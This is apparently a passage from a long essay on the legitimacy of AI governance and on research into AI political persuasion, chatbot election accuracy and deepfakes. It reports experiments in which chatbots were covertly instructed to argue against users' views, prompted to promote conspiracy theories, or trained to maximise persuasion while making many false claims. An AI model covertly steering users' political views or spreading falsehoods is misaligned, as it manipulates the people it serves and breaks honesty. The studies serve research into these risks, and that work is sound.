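All these arguments assume a group of people who ought to decide together. To show what happens without one, Scharpf borrows a thought experiment from the legal scholar Joseph Weiler in which Germany absorbs Denmark and gives the Danes full voting rights in the German parliament. The Danes would still be horrified, because majority rule is legitimate only among people who see themselves as one people. Scharpf concludes that the European Union, which lacks such a people, cannot use majority votes to impose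 serious sacrifices on a minority. Anyone who wants to govern AI globally faces the same problem on a larger scale.

Good results can partly justify rules that most people have not understood. Danes and Germans have problems that neither country can solve alone, and an institution that solves them gives both a reason to comply. Scharpf (2003) points out in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* that the justification needed depends on what is at stake. A rule that makes nearly everyone better off needs little, while one that takes away people's property or violates their deepest convictions needs a lot. Scharpf thinks this may be why few people questioned the EU's legitimacy for decades, since its policies did not seem to threaten much that voters cared about. Yet opening protected markets did harm some people, including hundreds of thousands who lost their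 jobs.

Output legitimacy seems well suited to a public that has lost some of its ability to deliberate. People can notice that they have stopped getting ill even if they never followed the argument about how to make water safe. Results could probably justify a standard for labelling AI-generated images, but a ban on a product that millions of people use every day would need further justification.

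But people still have to judge the results. If they can't, they may keep approving of an institution that is failing them, and their approval no longer shows that it works.

When voters can no longer tell good regulators from bad ones, bad regulators can last longer and good ones can be forced out much sooner. To use invented numbers, suppose that at each election voters have a 60% chance of forcing out a bad regulator and a 10% chance of forcing out a good one. On average, a bad regulator is then forced out after 1.7 elections and a good one after ten. If voters can't tell the two apart and have a 35% chance of forcing out either, the average for both is about 2.9 elections.

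Scharpf expects something similar when governments rely on results alone for their legitimacy. Share prices, unemployment or even floods and earthquakes then decide elections, whether or not the government had anything to do with them. In his view, public debate lets ordinary people form an opinion of a government's performance without becoming experts. An interest group has to present its demands as good for everyone, and its rivals can then attack that claim in public. So output legitimacy still depends on some of the public debate it was supposed to replace.

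Auditors, scientists and journalists can help by judging results on the public's behalf. But people need some reason to trust them over the ones a failing institution would recommend.

Scharpf thinks good results alone cannot justify rules in a national democracy. Elected legislatures stay in charge there because they can overrule independent agencies or end their independence with an ordinary law. The European Central Bank is much better protected, because changing its mandate takes a treaty amendment. In *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity*, Scharpf later described how Europe's arrangement collapsed in the euro crisis, when output legitimacy, which comes from good results, failed too.

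### Lafont's objection to shortcuts

If the public is struggling, governments could hand AI policy to experts or to a small panel of citizens chosen by lot. Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, calls this an anti-democratic shortcut because it skips justifying the rules to citizens and leaves them to defer blindly. Scientists can ignore a theory that experiments have refuted, and they may get to the truth faster by doing so. But because governments force people to obey, *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020) argues that those who make the rules owe a justification to everyone who has to live under them, including people whose views seem plainly wrong.

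People defer blindly, in Lafont's sense, if for all they know the decision could go either way, like a voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin. Someone who knows nothing about a technical question can still sensibly leave it to a delegate if they have some reason to expect the decision they would have made themselves with the right information. Lafont could therefore accept a rule that most people have not understood.

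Even having good reason to think the delegate will be right is not enough. Lafont gives the example of a decision to allow gene editing of human embryos. One person might support it because the technique is harmless, another because it would save enough lives to be worth the risk. Someone who accepts the verdict without understanding it doesn't know which of these reasons she is accepting, or which of her other beliefs she would have to give up, so she can obey the decision but can't endorse it as her own.

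Citizens' panels have a related problem when they split, because an outsider has no more reason to think the majority shares her values than to think the minority does.

One reply is that citizens already delegate most decisions. They leave interest rates to central banks and criminal verdicts to courts, and few people think this has ended self-government. Lafont takes the political scientist Jane Mansbridge to hold that deference is not blind as long as citizens authorised the delegate and can take the power back. Lafont responds that people who hand every decision to a dictator do not live in a democracy just because they may change their minds later.

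The dictator comparison is a stronger objection to a general grant of power than to an agency that has one task, a law that says what the task is for, and courts that can hold it to that law. A dictator may also control whether people ever get the chance to take the power back. Lafont accepts delegation in general, so the disagreement is only about whether citizens also need some reason to expect that the delegate's aims match their own.

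People can lose their reason to defer to an agency even if no institution changes. When they can no longer find out what the agency has been doing or whom its decisions favour, their deference becomes blind. The power to dismiss the agency also loses most of its value, because people no longer know when to use it.

### Six questions to ask of an institution

No single one of these arguments can decide whether an agency, a court, an international body or a company should make rules for AI. Between them, they suggest six questions:

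- **Who authorised it?** An expert can be right without having any right to give orders, so knowledge is not enough.
- **Who can contest it?** It matters whether ordinary people can do this in practice, or only companies with large legal departments.
- **Who answers for errors?** Every procedure makes mistakes, and officials who pay no price for them have less reason to avoid them.
- **Can it be reversed?** The case for delegation depends on people being able to take the power back.
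- **Does it have the knowledge and power to work?** Without both, it cannot claim legitimacy from its results, and Brennan's complaint about incompetent decisions applies to it too.
- **Will people accept it?** Scharpf argues that a government whose people see no duty to comply will be either ineffective or a police state.

Public acceptance means that people see a rule as legitimate, but it does not make the rule just. Acceptance still matters, because even a fair rule protects nobody if everyone evades it.

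### Drug approval as a test case

Hardly any patients could understand the trial data behind the pills they take, so drug approval is a useful test case for these questions. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs to approve.

The US Food and Drug Administration is clearly authorised, because elected politicians gave it a narrow job for reasons that most voters could follow. After a liquid medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress also required proof that drugs worked.

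Companies can contest the FDA's decisions more easily than other people can. If the FDA refuses a company's drug, the company can ask for a hearing and then go to court. But in 2024 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge by anti-abortion doctors to the FDA's rules on the abortion pill mifepristone, because the rules had not injured the doctors themselves.

Protest can work where lawsuits do not. In 1988 AIDS activists, some of whom had taught themselves how drug trials work, protested at FDA headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency did speed up. Pharmacology cannot settle how much risk a dying patient should be allowed to take, and on that question the patients had at least as good a claim to be heard as the experts.

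Accountability for errors is weaker. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits, while FDA officials faced hostile questions in the Senate. Approving a good drug too late gets much less attention, because the people who died waiting for it are usually harder to identify than those harmed by a bad drug. This gives officials a reason to approve drugs too slowly.

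The FDA can reverse an approval, though not always quickly. It approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on early evidence. In 2019, researchers reported that the drug did not work in a larger trial, and the agency withdrew its approval in 2023.

The FDA does best on knowledge and power. Companies must run trials and hand over the data before they can sell a new drug, so the agency doesn't have to look for evidence after the harm is done. A drawback is that fees from the same companies have paid for much of the review work since 1992.

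People mostly accept the FDA's system for approving drugs, in that they take what their doctors prescribe. But millions of Americans refused COVID-19 vaccines that the agency had cleared, so its approval does not guarantee trust.

Drug laws, clinical trials and the courts would probably keep working for some time if Americans became much worse at following public arguments about medicine. People would also still have some reason to defer to the FDA, since nearly everyone wants drugs that do more good than harm. But a false rumour could more easily turn people against a good drug, and patients would find it harder to organise as the AIDS activists did. If Congress slowly weakened the standards of proof at drug companies' request, few people outside the industry might notice.

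## Experiments on AI persuasion and political knowledge

Researchers can test whether a chatbot changes what people think by randomly assigning some people to talk to it, giving the others a different conversation or none, and comparing the two groups afterwards. Because assignment is random, a clear difference between large groups is probably due to the chatbot and not to the kind of person who likes using one. Most of these experiments measure how much AI can change people's opinions, and fewer measure what people learn from it.

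### How far one conversation can move people

The largest tests took place in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the position again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could have stopped much sooner and still been paid. On average, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

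Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message the same model had written. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people kept 36% to 42% of the original change in their views.

Hause Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around real elections and published them in *Nature* in December 2025. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,000 Americans spent about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. The bots moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that similar bots moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten points. About one in 25 American participants and one in ten Canadian and Polish participants said they had changed how they meant to vote, according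 to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, and a third of the US effect remained after a month.

These participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). Bots also moved Harris voters towards Trump, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. If both parties used equally persuasive bots on the same voters, much of the effect on the election result might cancel out.

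More recent models can persuade people better than professionals can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with champion debaters and political canvassers in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. According to Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the AI moved people's views about five points more than the professionals did. The conversations were in text, which favors a program that can write a paragraph of statistics in seconds over canvassers who are used to talking to people in person.

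Chatbots can change behaviour as well as survey answers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two studies in which chatbots tried to get people to sign real British petitions without revealing this aim. A control group chatted about topics such as fluoride or recycling.

### Persuasion through facts, some of them false

Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to each user, which many people worry chatbots will do, made a model only slightly more persuasive. Giving the model details such as someone's age, party and reasons for their opinion added about 0.4 points on average. Model size mattered somewhat more, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used in training adding about 1.6 points.

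The biggest gains in persuasiveness came from post-training (up to 51%), which shapes how a model behaves after it has learned to predict text, and from the instructions in the prompt (up to 27%). In one post-training method, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the most promising one. This raised a small open-source model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, at least matching a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. A campaign or a foreign government would therefore not need a leading AI company's cooperation to build a chatbot this persuasive.

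The most effective prompt, which told the model to give people a lot of facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that just said to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to appeal to a person's moral values worked less well than that basic prompt. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

This is partly reassuring, since people in a healthy debate should respond to evidence, but the evidence became less reliable as the chatbots became more persuasive. The researchers' AI fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals, rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt produced a 26.5-point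 shift among people who had initially disagreed. These combinations made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly but it did not change more minds, so falsehood doesn't seem to be what made the chatbots persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. But hardly anyone can check 22 claims during a conversation, so participants had no easy way to tell which ones were false.

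The errors may also favour one side. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can spread inaccuracies unevenly because of gaps in the models' knowledge, even if the models are instructed to be truthful. The models Hackenburg and colleagues tested all date from May 2025 or earlier, so the exact error rates may not hold for current ones.

### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

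In May 2025 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The insertions were clumsy, and people noticed. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what might happen if a company did the same thing subtly.

They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and built them a chatbot platform with web search, voice and file uploads, so that it could stand in for ChatGPT or Claude in daily life. People used it for four weeks before anything changed. In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks:

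- The stealth group had an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against the user's own view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone. It could do so only when the subject fitted naturally, and at most once in a conversation.
- The control group had the same assistant without those instructions.
- The overt group also had the ordinary assistant, but in the final survey each person had one conversation with a chatbot that argued against their view on UBI directly.

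The other two groups had a harmless conversation about autumn at the end of the survey, so that everyone had talked to a chatbot.

Velez and colleagues chose UBI to give stealth persuasion a good chance. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, and it fits into conversations about jobs or money. The results were still lopsided:

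| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift on a policy of $1,500 a month for everyone | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median length of the sentences naming UBI, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the group to ahead of about 64% of it, while a shift of 0.034 moves them ahead of about 51%. The one-point change on the policy item was too small to distinguish from no change, and weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

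One reason for the small effect is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had been in a conversation that mentioned UBI. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested conversations about the economy on the home page. This nearly doubled the share, but 40% of the stealth group still never had a conversation that mentioned UBI. The assistant raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and it would have had fewer chances to bring up many other political subjects.

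The fact that only some of the stealth group heard the intended argument can explain only part of the gap. Being in that group raised the share of people who heard the argument by 51 percentage points. If hearing it had worked as well as the overt conversation, which moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, the whole group would have moved by about half that, or 0.18. It moved by 0.034, so the argument was only about a fifth as effective on the people who heard it.

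Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark about UBI in a conversation about something else is much less persuasive than a sustained argument packed with information. People whose earlier conversations had offered many openings for the subject heard the argument more than twice as often as people with few openings, but they did not change their views more.

The models themselves were able to persuade people. In a separate experiment, one direct conversation with the same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, moved views on UBI by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. The researchers also gave the assistant a similar hidden prompt and paid people to discuss social media with it. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. So hidden instructions can work reasonably well when people are already discussing the subject.

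The stealth group was slightly more likely to say that the assistant seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues take this as evidence that a company could lose customers by persuading them covertly. That may be right, but people in the stealth group did not use the assistant significantly less during the eight weeks, and they trusted it about as much as the control group did.

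### What the field experiment leaves open

The experiment is good evidence against the fear that a company could swing millions of people on a chosen issue by quietly changing a chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence about other ways AI might shape opinion.

Velez and colleagues studied a single issue that most Americans rarely think about. They expect even smaller effects on polarised issues, where people are harder to persuade. They also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, which probably created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would. Both features suggest that stealth persuasion would have even less effect in practice.

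Other features of the study suggest that it could understate the effect. The researchers gave the assistant deliberately restrained instructions and did not retrain the models, although Hackenburg and colleagues had found that post-training could make a model much more persuasive. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. A determined company might achieve a larger effect, though Velez and colleagues point out that auditors could catch it by regularly sending chatbots the same questions and comparing the answers. Even a small effect could decide a close election or referendum.

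The bigger limitation is that the researchers slanted only one source. People in the stealth group still had their usual newspapers, search results and friends, and much of what they heard may have contradicted the assistant. Nobody has run a comparable experiment in which several popular chatbots lean the same way, or in which journalists, teachers and officials also rely on them. Those conditions would be closer to the worry about belief homogenisation, in which a shared slant spreads across thousands of topics without anyone intending it. The effect could then be much larger than 0.034, because fewer sources would contradict the slant, or it could be tiny, if most people go on ignoring politics.

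### Correcting false beliefs, and planting them

Across nine trials, conversations with AI chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, according to a review that Velez and colleagues cite. These trials alone don't establish that AI persuades well because its claims are true.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea with 3,996 Americans. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue either against it or for it. The models could substantially lower or raise belief, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Users' impressions are also a poor safeguard, because people rated the chatbots that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative than the ones that debunked them,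 and came away with more trust in AI.

The same experiments also point to a remedy. When the researchers told a model to give only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. A later correction could undo the damage. Chatbots that promoted conspiracies had little effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote, while chatbots that debunked them improved the posts a lot. Whether chatbots spread truth or falsehood thus depends heavily on how people set them up, which rules can govern, though the rules would be harder to enforce against someone running an open-source model at home.

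Fact-checking is a more routine use of chatbots. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 Americans, who rated their trust in political headlines, asked a chatbot about each one, and rated it again. One chatbot searched left-leaning outlets such as The Guardian, and another searched right-leaning ones such as Fox News. Both reduced trust in false headlines and raised it in true ones, even among people with the opposite politics. The main exception was that people gained less trust in a true headline when both the headline and the chatbot confirming it came from the other political side.

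The chatbots also changed people's trust when they gave the wrong answer or could not reach a verdict. A chatbot's mistakes can therefore make people doubt accurate news, and one popular fact-checker could make the same mistake for a very large number of readers. The result doesn't prove that people followed the chatbots blindly, because someone who weighs evidence carefully can still go wrong if a chatbot has chosen that evidence badly.

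### Does a warning help?

A short warning can cut AI's persuasive effect by about half. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. All participants talked to a model that tried to change their mind about housing or one of 15 other political questions. Before the conversation, some read a few sentences explaining that language models can sound confident when they are wrong, may have been prompted to persuade, and may present only one side.

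Without the warning, people's views moved about 8.4 points out of 100 toward the side the model argued for. The warning reduced this shift by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. Telling people which side the model would take gave no significant extra protection. Overall trust in AI hardly changed, so the warning did not simply make people dislike chatbots.

These participants read the warning shortly before the conversation, so the experiments can't show whether it would still work after people had seen it many times. Orchinik and Rand also leave open whether it would make people resist accurate information. A warning that halved the effect of good and bad arguments alike would help protect people from a dishonest chatbot, but they would also learn less from an honest one.

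In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who each held a mistaken belief about economic policy and discussed it with ChatGPT. The conversations corrected these beliefs 28% less when the researchers first told people that ChatGPT was biased against their party. A politician could get the same result by repeatedly attacking chatbots as partisan, whether or not the charge was fair. This gives some reason to worry about the reaction MacAskill and Moorhouse feared, in which people protect themselves by refusing to be persuaded of anything.

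### What people learn about politics

So far, experiments have not found that people who rely on chatbots know less than people who search the web. We would expect them to know less if chatbots routinely misinformed them. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had people in Britain research political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine, and tested their belief in true and false statements before and after.

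The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that knowledge rose by almost exactly the same amount in both groups. This was true for all four issues in the trial, and also when the researchers prompted the chatbots to be more persuasive.

Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* found similar results in the United States on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help, but not substantially more than people who used Google. The ChatGPT users did understand the material they found somewhat better.

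These trials are evidence against the simplest version of the decline claim, that chatbots leave people misinformed. But if people mostly use chatbots in place of a search engine, the public will know about as much as before. Any gain in public knowledge would come from people who would never have looked anything up without a chatbot, and a trial that tells everyone to do research can't measure how many such people there are.

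Learning facts also doesn't protect people from a one-sided case. Someone could learn ten true things about rent control from a chatbot that left out every argument against its position. They would score higher on a knowledge test, but their opinion might also have shifted a lot towards the chatbot's position.

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes an experiment in which 4,282 people in the United States, India and Singapore judged the accuracy of news headlines and images. Some had no help, and others had links, a written explanation or a chatbot. About a week later, the researchers tested how well the participants could judge news unaided. Working with the chatbot did not always teach people a skill they could use by themselves.

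That fits Yao's argument that good AI help can hide a lack of judgment. But failing to gain a skill is different from losing one. To detect a loss, researchers would have to follow people for much longer than a week and compare them with similar people who had kept practising.

### Changed opinions and the capacity to deliberate

Nearly all these experiments measure changes in opinion or knowledge, not the capacity to deliberate. Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as getting around their judgment by deceiving them. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, both could occur in the same conversation, since a chatbot might give someone five accurate reasons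 and two false ones.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few experiments that measured the quality of discussion as well as opinion, and found that the two did not change together. In the experiment, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that posed as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. People's positions on the issue hardly changed. But among those whose chatbot agreed with them, people who talked to a supposed member of the other party felt about four points warmer towards that party, on average, than people who talked to a supposed member of their own.

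When conversations went against people's expectations, such as when someone on their own side disagreed with them, the measured quality of deliberation stayed the same or improved. People enjoyed these conversations less, and most of the effects on polarisation had disappeared a month later. An experiment that recorded only people's own opinions would have found almost no effect.

Together with the conspiracy experiments, this suggests that a company that trains its chatbot to earn high ratings from users could unintentionally make the chatbot worse for public debate. People gave better ratings to chatbots that misled them, and were less satisfied with conversations that were at least as good for deliberation.

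*Search or Chat?* (2026) sets out a comparison of chatbots and search engines that measures whether people pick up new arguments on a debated topic and how critically they reason about it. These measures come closer than a factual knowledge score to capturing whether people hear opposing reasons and are willing to revise their views. Trials of AI-assisted group discussion come closer still, because people in a group have to answer one another.

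Even with better measures, an experiment that tests people individually can miss errors that a whole public shares, as in the example of the 101 voters who copy one answer. It also can't show how institutions respond to what citizens tell them. None of this research provides the annual rate of decline used in the two-clock model, or shows whether that rate is above zero.

A more suitable experiment would randomly assign whole towns or schools, not individuals, and run for a year or more. At the end, researchers would take the chatbots away and ask people to examine an unfamiliar proposal, hear the case against it and explain their decision to a local council that had promised to respond. This would be slow and expensive, and AI companies would probably have replaced the chatbots several times before it ended.

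## What has been observed in elections, news and everyday chatbot use

Researchers asked participants in the persuasion experiments to talk politics with a chatbot. Records of everyday use show how often people do this on their own and how good the answers are. It is much harder to find out whether AI has changed an election result.

### How much politics passes through chatbots

Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 4.3 million chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found that 3.9% had political content. Zu defined politics broadly enough to include a question about a benefits form. In the largest of the three datasets, 3.3% of conversations were political, and 4.8% of those concerned elections or voting, or about one in 630 of all conversations in that dataset.

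About 65% of the political messages asked for information or an explanation, 13% for help with writing and 12% for help with a document. Another 9% stated or argued for an opinion. After the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, political conversations in the United States became somewhat more likely to contain an opinion, and their language became somewhat more emotional and extreme. Political conversations in other countries did not change in this way.

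These conversations are not a representative sample. Some came from free services whose users had agreed to the release of their chats, and others from links that people had chosen to share, where the political share was 18.7%. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports a different estimate by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, that 5% to 18% of queries were political. Nagler used one of the same datasets, so the share seems to depend a lot on what a researcher counts as politics. ChatGPT users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so even if only 2% were political, that would be 360 million a week.

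Few Americans say in surveys that they rely on chatbots for news. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 15% of adults said they got news from a chatbot at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. Sixty-five percent said they never did, and only 1% preferred chatbots to other sources. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% used them for information about the midterms, although about half of adults use chatbots for something.

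But these figures leave out people who read AI answers without using a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 59% of adults now say they often see such summaries, up from 45% in 2025, though part of the rise may be people noticing them more. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (Xinhua, 2026) describes a survey in which about 40% of voters had already got election details from an AI search summary, while 1% considered AI their most credible source. If AI narrows the range of views in public, search summaries may contribute more than chatbots do, because far more people see them and few of those people chose to consult an AI.

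### How accurate the answers are

Chatbots are good at rejecting familiar lies about elections but make many small mistakes. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested this in 2026 by posing as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center says in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), that every chatbot disputed every theory, even when the researchers kept pressing. Yet half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down, so the AI companies were not to blame for all of them.

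*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a typical mistake. Asked whether someone could rig an election by bribing a single election worker, Claude correctly explained why this was implausible, but it also said that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

Practical questions about voting are riskier, because someone given a wrong deadline may lose their vote. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 answers from six models about elections in ten states. Of the English answers to ordinary voters' questions, 29% were incomplete, outdated or wrong. Meta's model twice gave the election date as 4 November instead of 3 November. The best model, GPT-5.5, gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, compared with 61% for Meta's. All six did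 worse in Spanish, averaging 55%, compared with 71% in English.

Bode and Groome report a more favourable result from Kevin Greene of Princeton, who found that most kinds of answers about voting were accurate 92% to 95% of the time. Much of the gap comes from how the researchers scored answers. De la Fuente and colleagues marked down correct answers that left out something a voter might need, and only 12% of the English answers they assessed were outdated or wrong. They also chose several states because the rules there had just changed or were in dispute.

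If the 8% of adults who used chatbots for midterm information had each asked one question about how to vote, and 12% of the answers had been outdated or wrong, roughly 1% of adults would have received a bad answer. The true figure for chatbots may be lower because most of these users asked about candidates or issues, but search summaries reach many more people.

Chatbots have more trouble with news than with voting rules because news changes every day. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants. The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sources, and a major inaccuracy in 20%.

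Giving chatbots access to the web has had mixed results. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks ten leading chatbots about false claims in the news. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the share of answers repeating the false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, refusals fell from 31% to zero, so the share of answers correcting the claim also rose, from 51% to about 65%. Among answers that weren't refusals, the share repeating the claim still rose from 26% to 35%.

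*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) describes a more recent test with encouraging results. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, NPR journalists asked several popular chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it. All of the chatbots and Google's AI summary pointed out that the question's premise was false. The newer models may be better, or NPR's questions may have been easier than NewsGuard's.

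An error rate alone doesn't show that chatbots leave people worse informed, because the alternatives also contain errors. The trials comparing chatbots with web search found that people learned about as much from either. Users also don't seem to trust everything they read. According to Haner, 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots told Pew that they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes.

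### Fakes in election campaigns

Just before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, phone calls in a cloned version of President Biden's voice told voters to "save your vote" for the general election. The fake audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make (Brennan Center, *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression*, 2024). A political operative later admitted to commissioning the calls. Biden won easily as a write-in candidate, but the result doesn't show how many people stayed home because of the calls.

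The best figures on fake election content cover how much people produce, rather than how many voters see it or how many votes it changes. Before the 2026 midterms, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 campaign, Xinhua reports. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) reports that most of the ads came from Republican campaigns. One ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11".

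Campaign spending gives some idea of how many people saw the ads, but not whether those people believed them. Viewers might take a cartoonish fake as an ordinary insult. Other ads were closer to deception. *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) describes AI ads in which a conservative nonprofit distorted the words and positions of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas.

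Foreign governments also produced content, but it is unclear how many people saw it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Ahmed writes that some outlets published them, but a story in a small outlet may have had very few readers.

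The evidence is weakest on votes. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) notes that Talarico was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms and that he won. But he might have won by more without the fakes.

Slovakia's election of September 2023 is a common example on the other side. Two days before the vote, a fake recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to talk to a journalist about buying votes. The law restricted campaign coverage in those two days, which made it harder to respond. Šimečka's party lost by about five percentage points. Nobody has shown that the recording decided the result, though many commentators called it the first election decided by a deepfake. Voters had plenty of other reasons to choose the winner, Robert Fico, a former prime minister who campaigned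 against military aid to Ukraine. In Ireland, a few days before the presidential election of October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing, and she won with 63% of the vote.

To measure the effect on votes, researchers would need to compare similar places where people did and did not see a fake. A campaign could do this by showing an ad in randomly chosen television markets, but it would have little reason to publish the result.

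### Real evidence dismissed as fake

In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was an AI fake. Thousands of people had attended, and several news organisations had filmed the crowd. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit of such a claim the "liar's dividend". Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can escape blame for something real by calling it fake.

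In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), the political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, people learned about a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read a statement from the politician denying it in this way. The false denial raised support for the politician when people had only read about the scandal, but it mostly failed when they had watched a video of it.

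The researchers ran these experiments between 2020 and 2022, when most people had good reason to think that a realistic video was genuine. Video may now offer less protection against a false denial. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that experts worry voters will start to doubt what is real as well as fall for fakes. A new version of the video experiment would be cheap to run, and we would probably learn more from it than from another count of deepfakes.

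Doubt can also spread without a politician encouraging it. In a study for *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain a deepfake of Barack Obama. The video left more people unsure than it deceived, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less.

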